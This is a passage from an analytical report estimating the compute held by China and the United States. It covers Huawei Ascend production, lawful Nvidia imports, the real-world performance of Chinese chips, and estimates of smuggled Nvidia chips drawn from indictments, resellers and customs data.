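The range depends mostly on how much compute Chinese firms rent, but a share of one half is unrealistic because they would have to rent every available chip in the world. King thinks they likely rent about 670,000 H100e. ChinaTalk's simulation gives a median of about 1 million, with a 90% interval of 0.6 to 1.8 million. This would put China's share by use at 14%, with a range of 12% to 17%.

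ChinaTalk also made a demand-side estimate of how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models. It came to about 2.8 million H100e, the same as ChinaTalk's supply-side total. The two analysts did not compare notes until they had finished, so the agreement is mildly reassuring. However, the demand-side analyst calls that method less precise and warns that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

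### Whether allies belong in the American bloc

According to Epoch AI's imports data, about 18% of world compute is outside the United States and China, and American companies own some of it. The five largest American cloud and internet companies own 71% of the world's compute, and adding CoreWeave and xAI brings the American share to about 78% at the end of 2025. It is unclear how to classify chips that non-American companies own in places such as France, Japan or Canada.

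Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for projects that foreign governments support to build their countries' own capacity. These projects accounted for about 15% of its AI sales in 2025, and Nvidia names Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as the main markets. Private companies own most of the chips.

The tiers of the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule are a poor guide to which bloc a country belongs to. The capped middle tier included countries as different as Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, and Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) points out that the rule gave these countries no way to move up a tier.

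A better test is whether Washington can allow or refuse the use of the chips. It can stop a French cloud company from buying more of them, and under the November 2026 rule it can make continued supply depend on whom the company serves, but it cannot order the company to lend its chips to an American laboratory. Allied compute therefore belongs in the American bloc when measuring how much Washington could keep from China, but a measure of how fast American developers can do research should include only the allied compute they rent.

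Counting third countries' compute as American doesn't change China's share and widens the gap only modestly. If every third country is included, the American bloc rises from 72% to 90% of world compute, or from about seven times China's share to nine times. That is an increase of a quarter, which the American stock adds in a little over two months at recent growth rates. A forecaster can give both versions. How individual third countries are classified affects the count of rented compute more than the size of the American bloc.

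### Compute in many firms and compute in one pool

No single company has access to all of its country's compute, whether that is China's 1.86 million H100e or America's 15 million. Google owns about 5 million H100e, more than twice the Chinese total including smuggled chips, but it divides them among its research laboratory, its own products and its cloud customers.

Comparisons between one American company and the whole of China are common. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. This comparison helps show the largest training run each side could attempt, because China's compute is divided among several companies. It would understate the American advantage if both governments took control of their AI industries, since the American government could then combine OpenAI's compute with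 Google's and Amazon's.

The Chinese state could probably direct more of the country's compute to one project than companies would on their own. But much of that compute would be hard to combine. More than half of the lawful stock is Huawei chips, which need different software from Nvidia's. That stock also includes about 1.5 million H20s, which are slow at training. Nvidia does not service smuggled chips, and ChinaTalk doubts how well they would work in large clusters. The state could pool rented chips only with the consent of the companies and governments that control them.

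A forecaster estimating the largest training run should therefore compare the biggest single user of compute in each bloc. Total compute is a better measure for research across a whole bloc, though competing companies repeat some of one another's experiments. If the forecaster assumes that governments take over, they should pool compute within both blocs or within neither.

### Errors in published figures

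Mixing dates causes the largest errors because the totals grow so fast. At 3.3-fold growth a year, the world's stock rises by about 80% in six months, so an analyst who divides a Chinese total from mid-2026 by a world total from the end of 2025 could report nearly twice the true share. Shares of new chips also differ from shares of all chips. The United States took 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026 but 72% of all the compute added since 2022.

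Mixed definitions are harder to spot. King writes that rentals, at 670,000 H100e, could be adding more than 60% to China's compute. That is correct if the base is only lawful chips, about 1.1 million H100e, but the increase is 36% if the base also includes smuggled chips. Official Chinese figures are hard to convert to H100e without knowing which numerical precision they use. A reader of ChinaTalk's article cited a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That is about 1.6 million H100e if the officials counted 16-bit operations, as Chinese agencies often do, but only 0.8 million if they counted 8-bit ones.

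Double counting usually happens when someone combines two sources. Smuggled chips are already in the world total, because Nvidia recorded the revenue when it sold them to a server maker or cloud company, so they should be added to China's total but not to the world's. Adding the 3% for smuggling to the 10% from customs data would count some chips twice. If rented chips are counted as China's, they have to be subtracted from their owner's total, or the shares of the two blocs and the third countries will add up to more than 100%.

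## Counting the chips China makes and imports lawfully

Most of the 1.2 million H100e of lawful chips in China at the end of 2025 came from Huawei and Nvidia, though Nvidia's lawful sales had almost stopped by then. In 2026 Huawei nearly doubled the number of chips it made, and Nvidia briefly sold H200s, then stopped again in November.

### Huawei's output

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and puts its output for 2026 at 1.5 million. The 2026 estimate starts from the supply of memory. Each type of Ascend uses a different kind of memory, and the supply of that kind limits how many chips Huawei can finish. Two Chinese companies, CXMT and the smaller XMC, have begun to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

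| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory without HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 0.51 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
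| All | | 1,500,000 | 0.59 | 880,000 |

The units and the total of 880,000 H100e come from Epoch AI. The figures for each type follow from the chips' ratings. The 950 performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about half the H100's rate. The 910C does not natively support the 8-bit floating-point format FP8, so Epoch AI compares its 16-bit speed with the H100's.

Huawei's newer chip, the 950, counts for less than the older 910C. The 950 has two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each, while the 910C has two of about 665. Epoch AI thinks Huawei used smaller dies for manufacturing reasons. TSMC made many of the 910C's dies, but the 950 depends on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, and larger dies are more likely to contain a defect.

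Compute has grown more slowly than units as a result. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts Huawei's 2025 output at 805,000 chips, of which 653,000 were 910Cs and the rest mostly 910Bs, an older type worth about 0.34 H100e each. Together, the 805,000 chips were worth about 570,000 H100e. From 2025 to 2026, units rose by almost 90% but compute by only about 55%.

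Nvidia will ship about 5.9 million chips in 2026, worth 23 million H100e, by Epoch AI's estimate. That is 3.9 H100e per chip, so Huawei's quarter of the units becomes a far smaller share of the compute:

Huawei's units ÷ Nvidia's units = 1.5 ÷ 5.9 = 25%

Huawei's average chip ÷ Nvidia's average chip = 0.59 ÷ 3.9 = 15%

Huawei's compute ÷ Nvidia's compute = 25% × 15% = 3.8%

Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, the result is only 6%.

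The figure for 2026 is still partly a forecast. Half the units are 950PRs, a count based on a press report of what Huawei planned to ship. Huawei scheduled the 950DT for the last quarter of the year, so a delay of a few months would move most of those 320,000 chips into 2027. Epoch AI notes that its total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends, but this adds little independent support because it is also the company's expectation.

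### Stocks that Huawei can use only once

Much of this output depended on foreign parts that Huawei cannot easily buy again. Huawei bought logic dies from TSMC through Sophgo, another Chinese chip designer, for roughly $500 million by Epoch AI's estimate. Patel and colleagues count more than 2.9 million of these dies. They expected the dies to run out by about mid-2026, but also expected SMIC to have enough capacity to replace them.

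Analysts often mistake the number of dies for the number of chips. A 910B has one logic die and a 910C has two, so the 805,000 Ascends of 2025 contained about 1.46 million dies. Counting each die as a chip would overstate Huawei's output by 80%. Some dies also never become chips. Patel and colleagues thought that SMIC could make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but that Huawei would not have enough memory to finish them all.

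The stock of HBM matters more because China has no equivalent replacement. Samsung sent 11.4 million stacks to China, according to Patel and colleagues, including 7 million in the month between the announcement and enforcement of the December 2024 controls. Other suppliers brought the total to 13 million. Each 910C needs eight 16-gigabyte stacks, so this was enough for about 1.6 million chips.

Epoch AI works out how much of it was left at the start of 2026. It assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stacks and that 80% of chips survive packaging:

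Huawei's stock = 13 million × 80% × 16 GB = 166 million GB

used by the end of 2025 = (300,000 × 64 GB + 610,000 × 128 GB) ÷ 80% = 122 million GB

left = about 45 million GB, enough for 45 million × 80% ÷ 128 ≈ 280,000 chips

The two products in the second line are the 910Bs and 910Cs that Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI then adds 150,000 chips because HBM smuggled in 2025 left part of the stockpile unused. This gives the 430,000 910Cs in the table. Epoch AI infers the smuggling from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, and calls this part of the estimate highly speculative.

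The 910Cs supply almost 40% of Huawei's compute for 2026, and in Epoch AI's model the stockpile runs out by the end of the year. Chips with Chinese HBM supply only about 14%. The growth from 2025 to 2026 is therefore a poor guide to later years, when output will depend on how fast CXMT expands and how much HBM Huawei can smuggle.

Forecasters underestimated how far Huawei could work around the HBM shortage. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025 unless more HBM was smuggled in. They expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Their chip estimate was close to Epoch AI's later figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM. But they did not anticipate the 950PR, which uses slower memory. They had considered such memory but thought it unsuitable for the leading language models.

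Huawei designed the 950PR for "prefill", the first of two stages in running a language model. In this stage, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. In the second stage, "decode", the chip produces the answer piece by piece and has to read the model's weights from memory again each time. Huawei keeps its scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the 950DT, which is better at decode.

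### Other Chinese makers

Huawei's domestic competitors have sold almost as many chips as it has, but far less compute. ChinaTalk adds up the known sales of nine companies, some only to the middle of 2025:

| Maker | Chips sold | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 |
| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 |
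| Iluvatar, MetaX, Moore Threads and Biren | 115,000 | 21,700 |

These 1.2 million chips come to about 204,000 H100e, or 0.17 H100e each. Huawei's 1.25 million chips over the same period come to about 700,000 H100e. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that Cambricon shipped 142,000 chips in 2025, which would be most of its total.

Estimates for 2026 depend on Huawei's share of the domestic market. Epoch AI puts Huawei at 80% of domestic AI compute. If that holds, the other makers add 220,000 H100e to Huawei's 880,000. The investment bank Morgan Stanley projected only 62% for Huawei, 14% for Cambricon and about 5% each for Baidu and Alibaba, according to The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China’s AI chip industry away from GPUs*. If these are shares of compute, the other makers would add 540,000 H100e. They are more likely shares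 of revenue, and 540,000 would then be too high if the smaller makers charge more per unit of compute. The other makers also need HBM or a substitute, and Epoch AI expects them to compete with Huawei for CXMT's supply.

### Lawful imports

Imports in 2025 were mostly H20s that arrived before April. ChinaTalk counts 1.5 million H20s sold to China in all. About a million Nvidia chips of all types entered China lawfully in 2024, according to an earlier Epoch AI analysis. If most of those were H20s, roughly half a million H20s arrived in early 2025, or about 75,000 H100e.

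The return of licences that summer changed little. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia recorded no H20 revenue from China in the quarter to July, although a few customers already had licences. Nvidia told investors that H20 sales were only about $50 million in the following quarter. At an assumed $12,000 a chip, that is about 4,000 H20s, or 600 H100e.

H200 sales in 2026 were larger, but the number of chips that reached Chinese data centres is uncertain. If each chip sold for $30,000, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales in the quarter to 25 October would be 80,000 H200s, or 80,000 H100e. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, says several large internet companies each received about 10,000 H200s, which suggests a somewhat lower number. It also cites an earlier report that China might approve fewer than 200,000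 in total.

According to the same report, about 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong. At $30,000 each, they would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times the quarter's revenue. Nvidia may have recorded the sales in other quarters, or the chips may still belong to Nvidia or its distributors. The 600,000 figure comes from two unnamed people and could also be wrong.

How a forecaster treats this stockpile affects the total more than any other choice about imports. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so a count by location could include 600,000 H100e, equal to two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year. A count of usable compute should exclude the chips while they sit unused in a warehouse, but list them separately because the Chinese government could release them quickly. Nvidia's halt may not prevent that, since the chips have already left Taiwan.

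Company forecasts do not reliably fill gaps in this record. In August 2026 Nvidia assumed no data-centre compute revenue from China for the coming quarter, but then earned the $2.4 billion. The November halt is also an unreliable guide to future sales, because Kress did not explain it or say whether it was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

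Orders are even less reliable than forecasts. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500s, a slower graphics card that complies with the export rules, worth over $35 billion at list price. Nvidia may fill only 5% to 10% of these orders, according to Stan's *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (2026). Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) gives a lower estimate of tens of thousands of cards by early 2027.

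If the card stays under the licensing threshold of 4,800 TPP, it counts as at most 0.3 H100e:

ordered: 3,000,000 × 0.3 = 900,000 H100e

delivered, at 5% to 10%: 45,000 to 90,000 H100e

An analyst who treated the orders as shipments would credit China with a second Huawei.

### Lawful additions in 2025 and 2026

| Source | H100e added in 2025 | H100e added in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 570,000 | 880,000 |
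| Other Chinese makers | About 140,000 | 220,000 to 540,000 |
| Nvidia H20 and H200 | About 75,000 | About 80,000 |
| Total | About 785,000 | 1.2 to 1.5 million |

The 2025 figure for other makers assumes that Huawei had 80% of domestic compute that year as well. The table leaves out the H200s in Hong Kong and the RTX cards, few of which are likely to arrive before the end of the year.

China's lawful stock therefore roughly doubles in 2026, but the additions equal only 5% to 7% of Nvidia's output for the year, and a smaller share of world output, which includes chips from Google, Amazon and AMD. Chinese makers supply more than 90% of the lawful additions. In 2024, Nvidia was still the larger source by number of chips. Epoch AI's earlier analysis cites only 200,000 Ascend 910Bs for that year, while Patel and colleagues put Huawei's 2024 shipments at 507,000.

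### The count by memory bandwidth

For decode, which depends mainly on how fast a chip can read its memory, a forecaster can divide each chip's bandwidth by the H100's 3.35 terabytes a second. The 950PR reaches 1.6 terabytes a second, the 910C 3.2 and the 950DT 4. For Huawei's output in 2026 this gives

(750,000 × 1.6 + 430,000 × 3.2 + 320,000 × 4) ÷ 3.35 ≈ 1.15 million H100s' worth of bandwidth

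Epoch AI applies this method only to chips with Chinese HBM, which supply the equivalent of 0.3 million H100s. Its figures imply about 21 million for Nvidia, so these chips amount to 1.4% of Nvidia's output, compared with about 0.5% by arithmetic. By the same method, Huawei's full output is 5% to 6% of Nvidia's, compared with 3.8% by arithmetic. The gap between Huawei and Nvidia is therefore narrower by this method, but still very large.

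Counting by memory bandwidth instead of processing power raises the H20's total much more. Each H20 has 4 terabytes per second of bandwidth, so the 1.5 million in China have as much as 1.8 million H100s, and more than all the Ascends of 2026. By processing power, they count as only 224,000 H100e. They are probably one of China's main resources for serving models to users.

### How well the chips work in practice

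A chip's rated speed is the speed it would reach if it were never idle. Treating rated speed as actual speed overstates the performance of Huawei's chips in particular, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's and its clusters need more chips for the same work. The evidence on the difference between rated and actual speed comes from one large data centre, a few training runs and a leaked transcript.

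#### The Horinger data centre

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how long chips can take to enter service. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) tracks the site in satellite images and treats moving cooling fans as a sign that a building is running. In February 2025, one building was structurally complete except for some cooling towers, but it did not appear fully operational until May 2026. The site's capacity rose from 19,000 H100e in June 2025 to 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August. Epoch AI expects another building to raise capacity to 104,000 in late December.

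These figures estimate installed chips and don't measure how heavily the chips are used. Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the area, a correction that many counts omit. Without it, the August figure would be about 107,000 H100e.

The site uses 170 megawatts for its computing equipment, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. American data centres use roughly 1.2 to 1.5 kilowatts, based on Epoch AI's figures. Higher power use is therefore another disadvantage of relying on 910Bs and 910Cs, though the newer 950DT may be more efficient.

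#### Training runs on Chinese chips

In the best-known attempt to train a leading model on Huawei's Ascend chips, DeepSeek could not complete a training run for R2, even though Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips, as Epoch AI recounts.

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, had more success in 2026. It trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Only about 48 billion of the parameters are active for each token, or piece of text, so the computation was much smaller than the headline number suggests. Cunningham uses the standard approximation of six operations per active parameter per token:

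6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10^25 operations

Meituan did not name the chip, but said it had less memory than the 80 gigabytes of Nvidia's H800. That rules out the 910C and the 950 and suggests the 910B or something similar. Fifty thousand 910Bs amount to only about 17,000 H100e. Cunningham estimates that training on them would have taken about 33 days, assuming the chips achieved 30% of their rated speed, as Huawei reported for an earlier run on about 6,000 Ascends.

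LongCat is good evidence that Chinese companies can train a large model on domestic chips. It is weaker evidence of how efficiently they can do so, because Meituan did not publish the length of the run, the share of the chips' rated speed it achieved or the time it lost to failures. Meituan did report that it never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model. LongCat performs at about the level of Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the frontier.

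Cunningham suggests that the final training run may take a fifth or less of the compute needed to develop a model, with much of the rest going to experiments. He estimates that 50,000 950DTs could complete the main training run for a model like Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, in about 49 days. The same number of Nvidia's GB300s could in theory do it in about five days.

#### The leaked DeepSeek transcript

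In July 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered investors' questions at a private meeting, and a transcript spread online. In it, Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips.

Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek then paused a funding round and that Liang was frustrated by the leak. This suggests that the transcript comes from a real meeting, but does not confirm each number in it. Liang was also speaking to potential investors, so he had reason to present DeepSeek's chip supply favourably.

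Cunningham tested the four-to-one ratio against the chips' specifications and his own model of how they perform:

| Measure | 950DTs needed to match one GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | About 2 |
| Rated arithmetic speed | About 5 |
| Running models | 2.9 to 3.3 |
| Training large models | 8 to 10 |

Liang's ratio is therefore reasonable for running models but far too generous for training. The same figures can be used to roughly correct the H100e ratings. A 950DT is rated at 0.51 H100e, but its performance relative to Nvidia's chips is closer to 0.8 when running models and 0.25 to 0.32 in training. If all 1.5 million Ascends of 2026 were used for training and performed as well as the 950DT, they would equal 380,000 to 470,000 H100e, about half the rated total. This estimate is optimistic, since the 950PR has much less bandwidth than the 950DT. It also relies on modeled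 performance, because Huawei has published few measurements from large clusters.

It is unclear from the transcript whether DeepSeek trained its V4 model on Huawei chips. Reuters reported that DeepSeek used Huawei's Ascend chips for some of the training, but did not make clear which stage. Cunningham calculates that 16,000 Ascends could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day with the smaller version of V4, against an estimated demand of 3 to 10 trillion. They could therefore plausibly serve DeepSeek's customers and do much of the refinement that follows initial training. DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to use Nvidia chips for the initial training of their most important models.

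## Estimating the chips smuggled into China

Some of the Nvidia chips that Chinese developers use entered China without the required American licence. Nobody publishes a count. Court cases, press investigations and resellers' advertisements each show part of the smuggling, so estimating the total requires judging how much has stayed hidden.

Chinese companies can use banned chips without smuggling them. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found "fingerprints" of Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, in Chinese models. The developers could have lawfully rented those chips in another country, in which case they would not count in smuggling estimates, which cover only hardware that physically entered China.

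Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate in April 2026. It follows smuggled chips from when someone outside China diverts them from a lawful supply chain to when someone inside China buys them. Researchers can count the same chips at either point, as diversion or as resale. The two counts should roughly agree, and adding them would count every chip twice.

### The estimate from diversion cases

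To estimate diversion, Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and investigative journalism for 2024 and 2025, covering about 157,000 chips (282,000 H100e). Two cases make up almost 90% of that compute. One is an alleged scheme to divert $2.5 billion of servers from the American company Supermicro (about 141,000 H100e). The other is the 50,000 chips (about 111,000 H100e) that Nvidia could not find when it audited Megaspeed. Ten smaller cases account for the remaining 30,000 H100e or so.

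The database leaves out attempts that are known to have failed, which can be large. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes a case in which prosecutors allege that three people ordered 750 servers for $170 million, but neither that order nor a later one went through. In a Florida case, 400 A100s reached China, but investigators stopped ten supercomputers and 50 H200s. Only the A100s belong in the count, and they add just 126 H100e.

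The total of 282,000 H100e needs three corrections:

- Some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers did, and anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips.
- Some allegations may be false or exaggerated. Epoch AI's median for their accuracy is 80%.
- Investigators and journalists miss many cases. Epoch AI assumes that they detect about 25% of diverted compute, with a 90% interval of 10% to 80%.

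A simple version of the calculation takes the middle of each range:

141,000 × 75% + 111,000 × 50% + 30,000 ≈ 192,000

192,000 × 80% ≈ 154,000

154,000 ÷ 25% ≈ 610,000 H100e

Epoch AI's own median is 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Both come from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and calculates the total to show how likely each total is. Skipping the first two corrections and dividing 282,000 by 25% would give 1.1 million, about twice Epoch AI's median.

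The detection rate matters far more than the other inputs:

| Share of diverted compute detected | Total smuggled, in H100e |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,540,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 33% | 470,000 |
| 50% | 310,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

These results cover almost all of Epoch AI's interval, so most of the uncertainty in the diversion estimate comes from this number. A note in the report gives a narrower interval of 10% to 60%, which would raise the lowest total to about 260,000.

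The evidence for a detection rate of 25% is indirect. Epoch AI draws on estimates that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It expects authorities to detect chip smuggling more often than some other illicit trades because a smuggler who is caught once often leaves records of earlier deals. That is reasonable, but tax evaders and chip smugglers face different investigators, so the detection rates may differ.

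A 25% detection rate would mean that about 460,000 H100e went unnoticed, equivalent to five more schemes the size of the Supermicro one or a very large number of small ones. The estimate is also sensitive to single cases. Nvidia now says it has located "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips, and removing them from the simple calculation lowers the total from 610,000 to about 435,000.

### The estimate from sellers in China

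Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise and reporters can find them. In mid-2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Some sold a few dozen at a time, and one dealer described an order for 2,000.

The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each with 204 to 12,000 chips a year. It also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such dealers and that end users arrange the rest. Because the ranges are so wide, the natural midpoint is the geometric one, the square root of the low value times the high value. That gives about 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each:

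75 × 1,600 ÷ 82% ≈ 146,000 chips

This calculation uses a typical seller, but a few very large ones probably handle much of the trade. One company reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips during the three months in 2025 when the United States blocked H20 sales. If sales per seller follow a lognormal distribution, which is often used for quantities with a few very large values, the average seller handles about 2,700 chips and the total rises to roughly 250,000 chips. Epoch AI's model falls between the two approaches.

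Over both years, the resale method gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Some of these sales may not have added to China's compute. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* found Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia, though it is unclear how many chips they have delivered.

Epoch AI then averages random draws from the two estimates, with more weight on the diversion estimate because the indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Despite the weights, the median is closer to the resale figure because averaging two distributions with long upper tails raises the median.

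Averaging the two estimates also narrows the interval, which is justified only to the extent that their errors are unrelated. The estimates share some evidence, including several dealers who appear in both, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than the combined interval.

### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the first estimate of this kind. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at about 140,000, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk then used that figure as the starting point for its own simulation of 2025. Epoch AI compares the medians:

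| | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (CNAS) | 169,000 |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 |
| H100e, 2025 | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |
| H100e, total to the end of 2025 | 452,000 (ChinaTalk) | 663,000 |

Epoch AI's total is 47% higher. Slightly more than half of the difference comes from estimating more chips, and the rest from assuming faster ones. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 83% of the chips were H100s or H200s, while CNAS assumes 67% and counts more of the older A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes about half were B200s or B300s, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumes. The evidence favours Epoch AI's assumption for 2025, since the *Financial Times* found that the B200 was the most widely available smuggled chip that year and the Supermicro indictment describes B200 shipments from April.

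The first two H100e figures in the middle column do not add up to 452,000. ChinaTalk counts each of the 140,000 chips from 2024 as one H100e, although some were A100s, each equal to about a third of an H100e.

The three estimates overlap substantially, but this is weak confirmation because Epoch AI took its resale method from CNAS and all three rely on many of the same news reports. The Supermicro case alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e, after prosecutors announced it.

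CNAS also roughly checked its figure against 132 offers of restricted chips that it found on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers' reported stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate their stock, and two of them may advertise the same servers.

### Trade records

Customs records are a better test because they don't depend on journalists or prosecutors finding a case. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.2 billion more in server imports from Malaysia than Malaysia recorded in server exports to China. Epoch AI, which published the comparison in September 2026, said the gap was consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Importers have little reason to hide the goods from Chinese customs because the restriction is American.

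The value of the gap can be converted into compute with the prices in known cases. The Supermicro servers work out at about 56,000 H100e per billion dollars:

$3.2 billion × 56,000 ≈ 180,000 H100e

Other cases imply about 44,000 to 65,000 H100e per billion dollars, so a fair range is 140,000 to 210,000 H100e. Prices inside China can be up to twice the manufacturer's price, so dividing resale revenue by the manufacturer's price will overstate the number of chips.

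Customs gaps can also have innocent causes. One country may record where goods were made and the other where they were last shipped from, and some of the servers may have held no restricted chips. Juniewicz, who made the comparison, therefore calls the data "consistent with" smuggling.

Even so, the result supports the lower half of Epoch AI's range. The alleged Supermicro scheme ran mainly through a company in Bangkok, so much of it may be missing from the Malaysian gap. If the two do not overlap, they add up to

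180,000 + 106,000 ≈ 290,000 H100e

which matches the bottom of Epoch AI's interval without any assumption about undetected cases. The trade records say little about the top of the interval, because chips can enter China from many other places.

### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people associated with Supermicro, including its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, with conspiring to send about $2.5 billion of servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. They did not charge Supermicro. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty on 8 October, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026).

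The indictment states that $510 million of the $2.5 billion in servers reached China in April and May 2025, or about 29,000 H100e at the average price for the case. It is less specific about the rest, but states that the Southeast Asian company lacked the capacity to use the quantities it bought and that most of its servers went to China. Epoch AI therefore counts at least half of the $2.5 billion as smuggled into China.

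Later evidence makes that assumption look reasonable. Grunewald, a co-author of the CNAS estimate, points out in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and that Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. Sun's plea makes it harder to dispute that the scheme existed, but does not show how many servers arrived.

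However, the case is a poor independent check on Epoch AI's total because it accounts for half of the allegedly smuggled compute that Epoch AI started from.

### Purchases in Chinese government records

C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese procurement documents and Asian trade data for restricted Nvidia chips. It found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million, that went to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025.

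These amounts are tiny compared with those in the other evidence. The 50 shipments are worth about half of one per cent of the alleged Supermicro scheme. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents name, and considers its figures almost certainly too low. The figures show how widely the chips have spread, since the buyers were in at least six cities, but they cannot be used to check an estimate of several hundred thousand H100e.

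A purchase of restricted chips isn't always evidence of recent smuggling. C4ADS's fact sheet *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* lists four A100s that a state institute bought and two A800s that a Shanghai university wanted to buy. Nvidia sold both types legally in China before the controls tightened, so a dealer could have had them in stock or bought them second-hand.

### Nvidia's denials and the official response

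Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. American officials suspect Megaspeed of smuggling, which the company denies, according to Grunewald. In October 2025 an Nvidia spokesman told The New York Times that employees visiting Megaspeed had "found no evidence of diversion" (*A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*). The Commerce Department would not confirm or deny an investigation. Officials have also reportedly pointed to gaps in Nvidia's checks on its customers (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*).

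Nvidia's general denial has become hard to defend. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over 130 B300 servers and described an Nvidia manager as the "central figure". China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) calls this the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over illegal exports. The case adds only about 2,400 H100e, assuming eight chips per server and about 2.3 H100e per chip.

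Nvidia also told Gerut that diversion is "a recipe for failure", because it does not service smuggled systems. The lack of service affects how useful the chips are, but it is no reason to think that few have been smuggled. According to Chinese financing documents, Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, which suggests that at least one leading developer uses smuggled chips. Moonshot disputes that it rents these servers.

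A recent allegation would change the estimates considerably if true. Two people who know a former Megaspeed executive say the executive helped arrange shipments of $7.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through Chinese companies that moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is about half of Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 chips. It is unclear how many of these chips overlap with known cases, so the allegation is a reason to take the upper half of the range seriously, but not to add 240,000 chips to the total.

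### Data that would narrow the range

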